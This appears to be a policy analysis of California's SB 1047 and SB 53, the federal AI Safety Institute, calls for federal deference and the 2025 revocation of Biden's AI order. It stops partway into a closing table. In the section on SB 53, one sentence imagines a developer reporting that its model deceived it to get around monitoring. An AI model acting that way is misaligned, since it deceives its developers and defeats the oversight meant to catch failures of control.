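The California Legislature's February 2024 text of SB 1047 placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state's own IT projects. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists the division's tasks. It would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, published anonymised incident reports and accredited outside firms to certify that developers met its standards. It would also have run confidential forums where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law, and helped legislators with AI bills on request.

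In this version, developers had to decide before training whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. Those that could not had to implement all "covered guidance", which included guidance from the division and NIST, as well as industry best practices. By July, the bill only required developers to consider the division's guidance.

In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection moved the division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency. There it became a separate unit under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed three members, from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the legislature's leaders would have chosen the other two. The committee considered this structure unfinished, and Wiener agreed to keep refining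 the board's makeup and responsibilities.

The June proposal would also have given the division indirect control over releases. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a model or offering it to the public, and only the division could accredit auditors. If the division had been slow to accredit them, it could have delayed releases without examining a model. The July text dropped accreditation. Developers would instead have hired an auditor every year, and the division would have issued guidance on conducting the audits.

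The 3 July version of SB 1047 gave the division twelve tasks, none of which involved testing a model. The division had to review certifications, update the compute thresholds, and describe the kinds of AI incident that might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. It also had to propose model jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill and consult a committee on open-source AI.

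### Fees and likely costs

The division would have charged developers fees, including one for submitting a certification, to cover its reasonable costs. The fees would have gone into a special fund, which the division could have spent only after the legislature appropriated the money. This arrangement would have reduced the burden on taxpayers, but legislators could still have left the division without a budget.

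BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists the last appropriations analysis of the bill on 5 August 2024, ten days before the committee approved the amendments that removed the division. Two estimates for later proposals suggest what such an office might cost. In August 2025, the California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 reported that the state Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight posts and outside consultants. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's fiscal adviser, estimated that a proposed ballot measure creating a commission to oversee frontier AI companies would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

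Neither proposal matches the division, but together they allow a rough calculation of the fees. The next table takes $20 million as the low end of "tens of millions". It uses 15 companies as the high case, which is the top of the Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate for its reporting rule, and three as an arbitrary low case.

| Annual cost of the office | Fee per company with 15 companies | Fee per company with three companies |
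|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $133,000 | $667,000 |
| $20 million | $1.3 million | $6.7 million |

Even the highest fee is less than 5 per cent of the cost of the $139 million training run in the earlier example. Developers could have afforded to fund a specialist regulator, but a few of them would have paid for all of it, and each would have had a strong interest in keeping the regulator small.

### Where the division's work went in August

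Wiener's office defended the division's removal by pointing out that the Attorney General had always been responsible for enforcement, and argued that the change simplified the structure without weakening accountability much. This argument holds for lawsuits, which the division could never have filed. But the Attorney General also lost the office that would have read the filings and pointed out possible violations.

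The table compares the July text with the California Legislature's enrolled version.

| Division's task in July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Update compute thresholds | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Issue safety guidance | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Issue guidance on audits | Government Operations Agency, as binding rules, with the board's approval |
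| Review certifications and publish a summary | Attorney General receives compliance statements, with no duty to review or summarise them |
| Publish anonymised incident reports | Attorney General receives the reports, with no duty to publish them |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | No replacement |
| Advise on AI emergencies | No replacement |
| Draft jury instructions | No replacement, but the bill lists factors for judging reasonable care |
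| Charge fees | No replacement |

The amendments strengthened the state's power over auditors, for whom the July text had offered only guidance. They also left the Government Operations Agency with three technical tasks and no fee income to pay for them. Civil penalties would not have funded the agency either, because they would have gone into an existing fund for the Attorney General's law enforcement work.

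The new board would have had nine members and more relevant expertise than the old one. The governor would have appointed five: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, critical infrastructure cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee the remaining two members.

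Board members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in an entity the board regulated. Taken literally, the financial interest rule excluded anyone who worked for or held shares in a company training covered models, so the industry member would have had to come from elsewhere in the industry. The bill also let whoever appointed a member remove that member at any time, which is in tension with the ban on taking instructions.

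The board's main power was to approve or reject the agency's regulations and guidance. The bill did not give it developers' filings, authority to investigate developers or any technical staff, though the governor could appoint an executive officer to run it. The board would have started work in January 2026, a year before the first regulations were due.

### The institute's money, people and partners in 2024

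The federal institute was also small. Congress provided $10 million for fiscal year 2024, which was five times what California's Department of Justice later expected to spend each year on SB 53, but no more than the low end of the estimate for the proposed state commission. California's legislature could have matched the institute's budget.

NIST, the parent agency of the US AI Safety Institute, was short of money when the executive order gave it more work. Congress appropriated about $1.46 billion for NIST in fiscal year 2024, roughly a tenth less than the year before, and less than 1 per cent of that went to the AI Safety Institute. Some NIST laboratories had leaking roofs, mould and power failures. NIST had to assign the order's guidelines and benchmarks to staff who already had other duties.

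The institute also had no basis in statute, so a later Commerce Secretary could change its name, priorities or staffing without an act of Congress. SB 1047 would have established California's board in the state's Government Code, so only the legislature could have abolished it, though legislators could still have refused to fund it.

The institute's main advantage was access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and to experts elsewhere in government and abroad. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed to develop tests together. In November the institute set up a task force on national security risks with the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Its members included national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons and have classified knowledge that a state agency could not obtain by hiring more people.

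| | Frontier Model Division (July 2024 text) | AI Safety Institute (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | State statute | Commerce Department decision and an appropriation |
| Money | Developers' fees, if the legislature appropriated them | $10 million for fiscal year 2024 |
| Staff | No number or qualifications set | Its own evaluators, with help from other agencies and Britain |
| What developers supplied | Safety protocols, certifications, audit reports and incident reports | Models, before and after release, by agreement |
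| Tests of its own | None planned | Biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development |
| Power over developers | Could set compute thresholds and charge fees, and advise the Attorney General | None |
| Outside expertise | Board and advisory committees | Energy Department, intelligence and defence agencies, and the UK institute |

### Whether only Washington had the expertise

The claim that only Washington could oversee frontier AI is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a government needs people who know how to build one and a secure place to run the test. California's state government had neither, but SB 1047 did not need either because it required developers to run the tests themselves and hire outside auditors to check their compliance.

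Enforcing those duties takes different skills. If Alder, the imaginary developer, states that its model did worse than human experts on a set of biology questions, a legal analyst can check that the statement arrived on time with the right signature, and an auditor can check whether Alder ran the test it promised in its protocol. These are ordinary tasks for a regulator, and California already had lawyers, investigators and courts to support them.

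It is harder to judge whether Alder ran the *right* test. For instance, bioinformatics software helped the upgraded Sonnet outperform human experts on some biology questions. If Alder tested its model without such software, its result could be accurate and still understate the danger. A reviewer who did not know this might accept the filing. If the case reached court, the Attorney General would have needed an expert witness to explain why the test was inadequate.

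Some of the division's tasks required this deeper knowledge. Checking that forms are complete does not equip an office to write useful guidance on preventing catastrophic misuse or decide how much compute makes a model dangerous. The August amendments gave both tasks to a general administrative agency and removed the specialist office that would have learned from reading developers' filings. On this point, critics of California's capacity had a better case against the final bill than against the July version.

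The enrolled bill partly made up for California's shortage of qualified staff by tying the agency's guidance and audit rules to those of the institute and NIST, so its staff would not have had to start from nothing. California could have gone beyond this federal minimum, but the link would have been most useful where federal guidance was detailed. If Washington had stopped producing guidance, California could have written its own, but would have had few people qualified to do it.

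California also had experts outside its government, at universities and national laboratories in the state. SB 1047 would have created a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Its members would have come from groups that included universities, national laboratories, labour organisations and AI specialists. The consortium would also have had to study the state's technology workforce, but it would have had no role in reviewing developers. This part of the bill would have taken effect only if a budget act funded it.

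The bill would have given Sacramento enough expertise to handle late filings, missing audits and broken promises. In a dispute over whether a biology or cyber test was good enough, the state would have relied on auditors, paid consultants and whatever the U.S. AI Safety Institute had published. This arrangement is common in regulation, but it gives a lot of influence to auditors whom the developers choose and pay.

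### The federal institute after 2024

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and NIST dismissed dozens of recently hired employees across the agency over the following weeks. The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June without needing a vote in Congress, which shows how much the institute depended on the department's leadership.

CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations and helped find weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards, but this is better evidence of skill than of capacity. The number of evaluations does not show how thorough each one was or how many models CAISI could test at once. If several developers finish models in the same month, a small team may have to either test each one briefly or test only some of them properly.

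Executive Order 14409 also spread the federal work across more agencies. The National Security Agency's role brings in the government's strongest expertise on hacking, but the public has less information about how the government reaches its decisions because the benchmark is classified.

### Who carries out SB 53

SB 53 asks less of California's government than SB 1047 would have. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, divides the work among four existing bodies:

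- The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, as well as developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- The Attorney General enforces the law and receives reports from whistleblowers.
- The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.
- The Government Operations Agency houses a new CalCompute consortium, if the legislature funds it.

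Neither the Attorney General nor the Department of Technology can change the compute threshold. The legislature removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions and gave the Department only an advisory role. The state therefore does not need staff who can set a technical limit by regulation, but any new limit requires a new statute.

The choice of the Office of Emergency Services recalls the division's task of advising on AI emergencies. The office has experience with urgent reports and secret information, and it oversees the state's cybersecurity centre. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), the governor's budget for 2026–27 gave the office $3 billion and 1,914 positions for all its work, including earthquake safety and disaster recovery. About $2.4 billion was for special programmes and grants, and federal funds supplied $2.2 billion of the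 total. These figures do not show how many of the office's staff understand frontier models.

The volume of paperwork should be manageable. A large frontier developer normally sends a summary of internal risks every three months, so five such developers would send 20 a year, plus any incident reports. These documents will be harder to understand. A developer might report that its model had deceived it to get around monitoring. Someone at the office would have to judge whether this was an isolated fault or a sign that the developer's controls did not work.

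The Department of Justice's estimate is the clearest evidence of the staff California had in mind. It covered eight posts in the department's Consumer Protection Section for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. None were for AI researchers, and the department planned to hire consultants for outside expertise. It made the estimate for an earlier version of the bill, under which it would have reviewed incident reports itself. The final law gave that work to the Office of Emergency Services, so the department may need fewer people.

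SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks. It does not specify how safe developers' models must be. An attorney can therefore check compliance with much of the law by comparing a company's promises with its conduct, though a dispute over a technical promise would require an expert.

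The legislature also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A large developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the law does not require it to hire them. The state therefore gave up the auditors that it would have relied on under SB 1047 to make up for its lack of technical staff.

Two California measures in 2026 returned to the problem of technical capacity. SB 813 deals with independent verification of AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with the registration of AI auditors. Both rely on private expertise, so the state can improve oversight without building a testing laboratory. A register can help the state learn who audits AI systems and whether the same firms keep appearing, but it cannot by itself make developers hire auditors or make auditors good at finding dangerous capabilities. The state would still need some technical staff of its own to tell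 a careful audit from a superficial one.

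## The calls for California to defer to federal bodies

California's shortage of AI specialists was one reason for the federal government to take the lead. Members of Congress, trade groups and OpenAI gave several others in August 2024, as SB 1047 approached its final votes. Most of them asked only for the bill's defeat. The clearest request that California defer to the federal government came from two members of Congress on 19 August.

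### Who asked for what

Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat, was the senior minority member of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which has jurisdiction over AI. On 7 August she wrote to Wiener, urging the legislature to put the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported its whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, and she did not claim that only Congress should regulate frontier AI.

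Eight days later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) wrote to Newsom, asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, they acknowledged that it was "somewhat unusual" for sitting members of Congress to comment on state legislation. They sent the letter shortly before the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved its amendments, so it addressed the older, stricter text.

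On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again, this time to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. They welcomed the amendments but still opposed the bill. They argued that the federal interest is sometimes so substantial that state legislatures "should defer to the federal legislative efforts", and that SB 1047 dealt with such subjects. They were asking California to wait for a law that Congress had not yet passed, and their letter does not mention Executive Order 14110.

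Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. In *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018), she had praised Wiener for a state bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Supporting that bill and opposing SB 1047 is not necessarily inconsistent. Lofgren and Eshoo had also defended California's privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act against federal preemption.

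Industry groups made similar requests. On 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), for a coalition of business groups, asked Assembly members to vote against the bill and support a national approach. A week later, SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), a letter from the two technology trade associations and other groups, told Newsom the bill would weaken national security.

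OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in the week before the Assembly vote, according to techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness. He preferred one set of federal policies to a patchwork of state laws.

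Anthropic objected to parts of the bill without concluding that California should leave the subject alone. Government Technology credits the company with suggesting several of the August amendments, including removing the Frontier Model Division and limiting lawsuits before any harm occurs. None of these changes gave any authority to the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

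The White House, the Commerce Department and the AI Safety Institute are not known to have publicly supported or opposed SB 1047. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* describes opposition from large companies, open-source groups and members of Congress, but none from the executive branch. The closest thing to an executive-branch view was a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency. It advised the government to monitor open models, whose weights anyone can download, but not to restrict them for now. Lofgren used this advice to argue against the bill, though it concerned open models in general.

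### Whether the science was ready

Lofgren argued that AI safety had no reasonably reliable way to measure the dangers that SB 1047 would require companies to assess. Without standardised evaluations, she wrote, a developer could not confidently determine whether its model could cause a critical harm. A careful company might therefore run every test it could think of and still face a lawsuit. A poor test might also reassure the public about a dangerous model.

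Lofgren and Eshoo added that specialists disagreed about the field's scope, categories and definitions. They cited a dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. A statistical analysis had found that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. The choice of scoring method can therefore also affect whether a model looks dangerous.

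Lofgren also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She thought the bill neglected harms that were already happening, such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that legislators would never pass any law if they waited for standards to become completely clear. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. As for present harms, the legislature was still considering about 30 other AI bills, including several on deepfakes and one on automated decisions.

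Wiener's best evidence that testing was possible was that the largest developers had already promised it to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul. Writing for Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, Gandhi made the same point in *Setting the Record Straight*. But a company can promise to run tests without believing that they are accurate enough to decide a lawsuit, because it keeps its promise even if a voluntary test turns out to be poor.

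The dispute therefore depends on what the bill expected from the tests. Lofgren's objection was strong when she first wrote, because the bill then required "reasonable assurance" and developers would have had to vouch for their models using methods that experts still disputed. It was weaker against the amended standard of reasonable care, which allows for the limits of current knowledge. The letter of 19 August repeats the objection without discussing the new standard, though Lofgren and Eshoo attached a staff memo on the amendments.

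### Whether the bill made NIST's guidance binding

In her first letter, Lofgren also wrote that the bill required firms "to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and NIST, and that this guidance did not yet exist.

The claim that firms had to follow NIST's guidance fits the bill as introduced in February 2024, which would have required developers to "incorporate all covered guidance", including NIST's, when they assessed a model's hazards before training.

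The legislature had dropped that duty by the time Lofgren wrote. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists no version between 3 July and 19 August, so the July text was still current on 7 August. It only required developers to consider guidance from the planned Frontier Model Division. The February and final texts both gave NIST's guidance the same legal weight as the state's, so NIST's was almost certainly not binding in July either.

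Under section 22603(i) of the enrolled bill, a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from the AI Safety Institute, NIST, the Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting organisations. Developers had to consider the guidance but did not have to follow it. Section 22604(b) gave operators of computing clusters a similar duty. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that developers "should" consider guidance, which slightly understates the duty.

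Suppose NIST recommended a particular way to test a model with its safeguards removed. Alder, the imaginary developer, could study the recommendation, decide that another method would find the same dangers, and use that method instead while still complying with section 22603(i). If Alder never looked at the recommendation, it would be breaking the law.

The guidance could also have mattered in court. If Alder's model had caused a disaster, the Attorney General could have cited a NIST recommendation that Alder had rejected for no good reason as evidence that it had not investigated the risks rigorously. The rigor of that investigation was one of the factors in judging reasonable care. Lofgren overstated the duty, but a cautious company would probably have followed most of the guidance anyway.

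### What NIST had published by August 2024

The claim that the guidance did not exist was partly wrong. Wiener's reply cites two NIST documents from July 2024, both products of work assigned by section 4.1 of the executive order.

NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), a final document, applied the agency's general framework for managing AI risk to models that generate text, images and other content. It identified help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an area of concern, and Wiener noted that it recommended thorough testing and monitoring for such capabilities.

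*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) was closer to the subject of SB 1047, but it was only a draft for public comment. It set out seven objectives for developers: to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, address it before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about what they had done. Much of this resembles the duties in the bill, though NIST's version was voluntary.

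Gandhi wrote that the opponents' claim was "incorrect on two counts", because the bill did not make the guidance mandatory and NIST had published guidance in July. He was right on the first count, but on the second he left out that the more relevant document was a draft, as Wiener had acknowledged. Lofgren's narrower point about standardised evaluations also holds, because the two documents recommended good practices but neither provided an agreed test with a pass mark that could show a model was safe.

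### Whether federal bodies had the expertise

Lofgren and Eshoo based much of their case on what Congress and federal agencies already knew. They had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they credited with leading to NIST's risk management framework. The Science Committee had held 15 hearings since 2019 that focused heavily on AI risks. Its minority staff were mainly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts, who regularly consulted researchers, companies and federal agencies. A state legislature would have struggled to match this expertise, and its new board would have had to build such connections from nothing.

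Lofgren and Eshoo's case was strongest on weapons. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone with dangerous instructions still needs materials and equipment, many of which federal agencies already control. Such controls work no matter which model produced the instructions, even if a developer released an open model in another state and Californians downloaded it. Lofgren and Eshoo thought SB 1047 could not close that gap.

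Controls on materials would do much less to prevent the other critical harms the bill covers. Attacking a power grid over the internet does not require a restricted chemical, and neither does damage caused by a model acting on its own.

Wiener doubted that Congress would pass a law, though he did not dispute its expertise. Apart from the ban on TikTok, he wrote, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks, and California had stepped in on data privacy, social media and net neutrality. Lofgren's party was in the minority in the House, so even an excellent bill drafted by her committee's staff would need Republican votes to pass.

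Despite its expertise, the AI Safety Institute also had no authority over developers, who were free to refuse its tests. SB 1047 tried to combine federal knowledge with state enforcement by requiring developers to consider the institute's guidance. Lofgren and Eshoo gave good reasons for California to rely on federal experts, but they needed a further reason for the state not to enforce safety duties at all, and they appealed to the national interest.

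### Whether one national rule would have been better

A developer usually trains a model once and releases it across the country. If every state set its own tests, audits and deadlines, the developer would have to satisfy all of them. It would probably design its procedures around the strictest state, which would then set policy for people who could not vote there. The California Chamber of Commerce warned about such fragmentation. Lofgren and Eshoo added that AI crosses national borders, and that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries and confirm that they kept their commitments. They feared that a restrictive law in California would endanger the country's lead over China.

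Lofgren expected some companies to incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. She cited Meta, which had decided not to release advanced multimodal models (those that handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe because of European regulations.

Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. A developer could avoid it only by leaving the market of what was then the world's fifth-largest economy. He said that similar warnings before California passed its privacy law had proved false. This is a good answer to the threat that companies would move their headquarters, but a less convincing one to the Meta example, because Meta stayed in Europe and only held back a product. The bill's reach also supports the complaint about national policy, since a Texas developer with customers in California would have had to follow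 California's rules.

In the sponsors' main reply, Gandhi told the members of Congress that if they thought state action was inappropriate, they should write a federal law on the same risks, which could override California's. SB 1047 did not apply where federal law preempted it, so it could have served as a temporary measure. Opponents could answer that temporary rules tend to last, because companies would build their compliance systems around them, other states might copy them, and Congress would find it harder to replace several state laws than to write the first law itself.

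In August 2024 there was little national regulation for California to defer to. The Chamber of Commerce cited the White House's voluntary commitments, which many Chamber members had signed, as an example of a national approach. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) notes that the executive order did not directly regulate private industry beyond possible national security implications. Large developers had to report to the Commerce Department, but no federal rule required them to test a model or hold back a dangerous one.

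State laws did not form much of a patchwork either. Colorado had passed what Foley & Lardner (2024) call the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, but it dealt with consumer protection. No other state had a law on catastrophic risks that a developer would have had to reconcile with SB 1047. The case for one national rule was a good reason for Congress to act, but it was a reason for California to wait only if Congress was going to act soon.

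### What Newsom's veto message says

Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto the bill. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) urged him to judge the bill on its text, because opponents had misdescribed several provisions, including the shutdown requirement and which developers the bill covered.

Newsom's veto message of 29 September focuses on the bill's use of model size. He thought the central question was whether to regulate models according to their cost and computing power or their actual risks. Besides his warning about smaller models, he objected that the bill ignored how people used a system. Roll Call quotes his complaint that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. On this view, the bill also should have covered small models used for risky tasks, such as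 helping to run a power station.

Newsom mentioned the U.S. AI Safety Institute once in the message, noting that it was developing evidence-based guidance on national security risks. He then said that California agencies, under an order he had issued in September 2023, were studying how AI might threaten the state's critical infrastructure. He presented both as examples of expert work that could inform policymakers. He did not propose that the institute regulate developers or that California wait for the institute to finish its guidance.

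Newsom rejected the broader call for deference, disagreeing with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a "California-only approach" might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on empirical evidence and science. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

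Newsom vetoed the bill mainly over its focus on model size, and partly because he accepted a version of Lofgren's argument that the evidence was too thin. He used that argument to ask for a better state law and did not adopt the argument that a single national rule was preferable.

Newsom's veto message may not give all his reasons. Roll Call reports that he acted at the urging of critics who included members of Congress. Lofgren had told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words to describe the purpose of the institute's guidance. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that his office had read the letters closely. He left out their conclusion that the subject belonged to Congress.

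Wiener responded that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was nearly true, since the executive order required developers only to report.

Lofgren interpreted the outcome differently from Newsom. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), issued the same day, she repeated that any framework for AI risk should use empirical data, which was also Newsom's position. But she added that AI risk "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance". Congress had not yet passed a law on frontier models, and the administration's work rested largely on an executive order that the next president could revoke.

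## What the January 2025 revocation ended and what it left in place

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than four months after Newsom's veto. The revocation ended developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department. The AI Safety Institute, its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST's published guidance outlasted the order because none of them depended on it.

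### The revocation and the review

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148, revokes 78 orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order is 59th on the list. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI or explain why developers should stop reporting. Executive Order 14148 also instructs the directors of two White House policy councils to review what agencies did under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions where appropriate.

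Trump gave his reasons three days later in *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025). According to the order, the United States needed AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and some existing policies were barriers to innovation. The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order does not identify the reporting duty as one of the barriers or estimate its cost.

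Executive Order 14179 required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions until they could finish doing so. The review was necessary because the revocation did not by itself undo work that agencies had already completed under their own legal powers.

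A program can also stop even though the law still authorizes it. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, Robusto expected career officials to halt new work under the revoked order and resume it only if the new administration approved. On 20 January, Trump had also frozen unfinished regulations across the government.

| Federal measure | Basis apart from Biden's order | Outcome |
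|---|---|---|
| Developers' reporting duty | Defense Production Act | Ended in law |
| Rule requiring quarterly reports | Defense Production Act | Lapsed in practice |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Trump's 2021 order | Authority survived, but the rule lapsed in practice |
| Reports of foreign customers' training runs | No other presidential instruction | Instruction ended in law |
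| NIST's guidance | NIST's general powers | Survived as voluntary guidance |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department's general powers | Survived as CAISI |
| Testing agreements | Consent of NIST and the companies | Survived, with later changes |
| October 2024 national security memorandum | Separate presidential memorandum | Survived until June 2026 |

### The reporting duty and its unfinished rule

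The revocation cancelled the instruction to collect reports "on an ongoing basis", but it did not change the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security could still have sent AI companies a new survey under section 705 if it had a defence purpose for one. Section 705's confidentiality protections also still covered what companies had already told the Bureau.

The proposed rule on quarterly reports was in a weaker position. *AI tug-of-war*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not issued a final version before the revocation. The Bureau (2024) had described the rule as setting reporting requirements "under" Biden's order. The draft also cited the Defense Production Act, but the Bureau would still have had to rewrite its justification to finish the rule. Robusto thought the rule was unlikely to survive unchanged because some Republicans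 in Congress considered it a misuse of the Act.

The Bureau did not drop the rule immediately. Agencies periodically publish agendas of the regulations they are working on, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) lists the reporting rule at the final stage in December 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists it at the same stage in the Trump administration's first agenda, published in September 2025. This could mean that the Bureau still wanted some version of the rule, or only that nobody had removed it from the list. Either way, the Bureau had not finalised the rule by July 2026, so it had lapsed in practice.

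The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips and model weights. The Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and stopped enforcing it, but the law firm Pillsbury warns exporters that it "remains codified and legally in effect" and advises them to keep checking their transactions against it. If the Bureau had finished the reporting rule in time, AI developers might have faced the same uncertainty, with a duty still in the regulations that the agency was unwilling to enforce.

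### The cloud customer rule

The rule on foreign cloud customers had a legal basis in Trump's own January 2021 order on identity checks. Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021) explain in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* that this order relied on the 2015 national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, Trump reported that he had revoked Biden's order and that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect".

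The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* cites both Trump's 2021 order and Biden's. Commerce could therefore have finalized the identity checks on providers' direct customers under Trump's order alone. It would probably have needed a new presidential instruction to require reports on large training runs, because the emergency powers law gives its powers to the president, and only Biden's order had applied them to AI training.

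Commerce does not appear to have finished either part. The December 2024 agenda listed the customer rule at the final stage, but the rule is missing from Export Compliance Daily's highlights of the next agenda. Those highlights include a proposed rule on cloud computing, but that rule concerns the security of technology supply chains, and the 2024 agenda listed it separately from the customer rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, a tracker entry, records no step after the comment period closed. None of this proves that Commerce formally withdrew the proposal, but providers had no final rule to obey.

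### NIST's guidance, the institute and its agreements

NIST's guidance had always been voluntary, so the revocation did not change its legal force. Robusto expected finished documents, such as the profile on generative AI, to survive unless the new administration objected to something in them. But the revocation canceled the order's instructions to produce more guidance, so later drafts depended on NIST's own priorities.

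The Commerce Department had created the AI Safety Institute under its existing powers, so the institute's staff could continue working until told to stop. Robusto predicted that the administration would at least rename the institute to emphasise innovation and American leadership, and Commerce renamed it in June 2025. His organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had co-led a coalition of more than 45 groups, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that wanted Congress to establish the institute in law. This broad industry support may have helped the institute survive.

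The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued under the new name, since they were based on the parties' consent. The Trump administration wanted much of the work to continue. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, according to CSIS, which considers this a continuation of earlier policy.

### The national security memorandum

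National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, dealt with how defence and intelligence agencies should use AI. It stemmed from Biden's order but was a separate document, and was not among the 78 that Trump revoked on his first day in office. Trump gave his national security adviser until 6 March 2025 to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

Trump left this one in force for more than 16 months after revoking the AI order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced the guidance issued under it. The new memorandum tells agencies to adopt advanced models faster and to make sure no supplier can disable or substantially change an AI system their work depends on. It affects companies mainly through government contracts. Agencies must generally end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly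 act against the policy, but joint security research and red-team exercises are voluntary for companies.

Biden's order had also produced guidance on how civilian agencies should use AI. Executive Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two of the memoranda containing that guidance. By June 2026 the White House was citing a newer memorandum, M-25-21, as its guidance for civilian systems.

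### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

California statutes normally take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, and SB 1047's enrolled text set no later date for most of its duties. If the governor had signed the bill, those duties would have been in force for almost three weeks on 21 January 2025, the day after the revocation.

| Date | What SB 1047 would have added |
|---|---|
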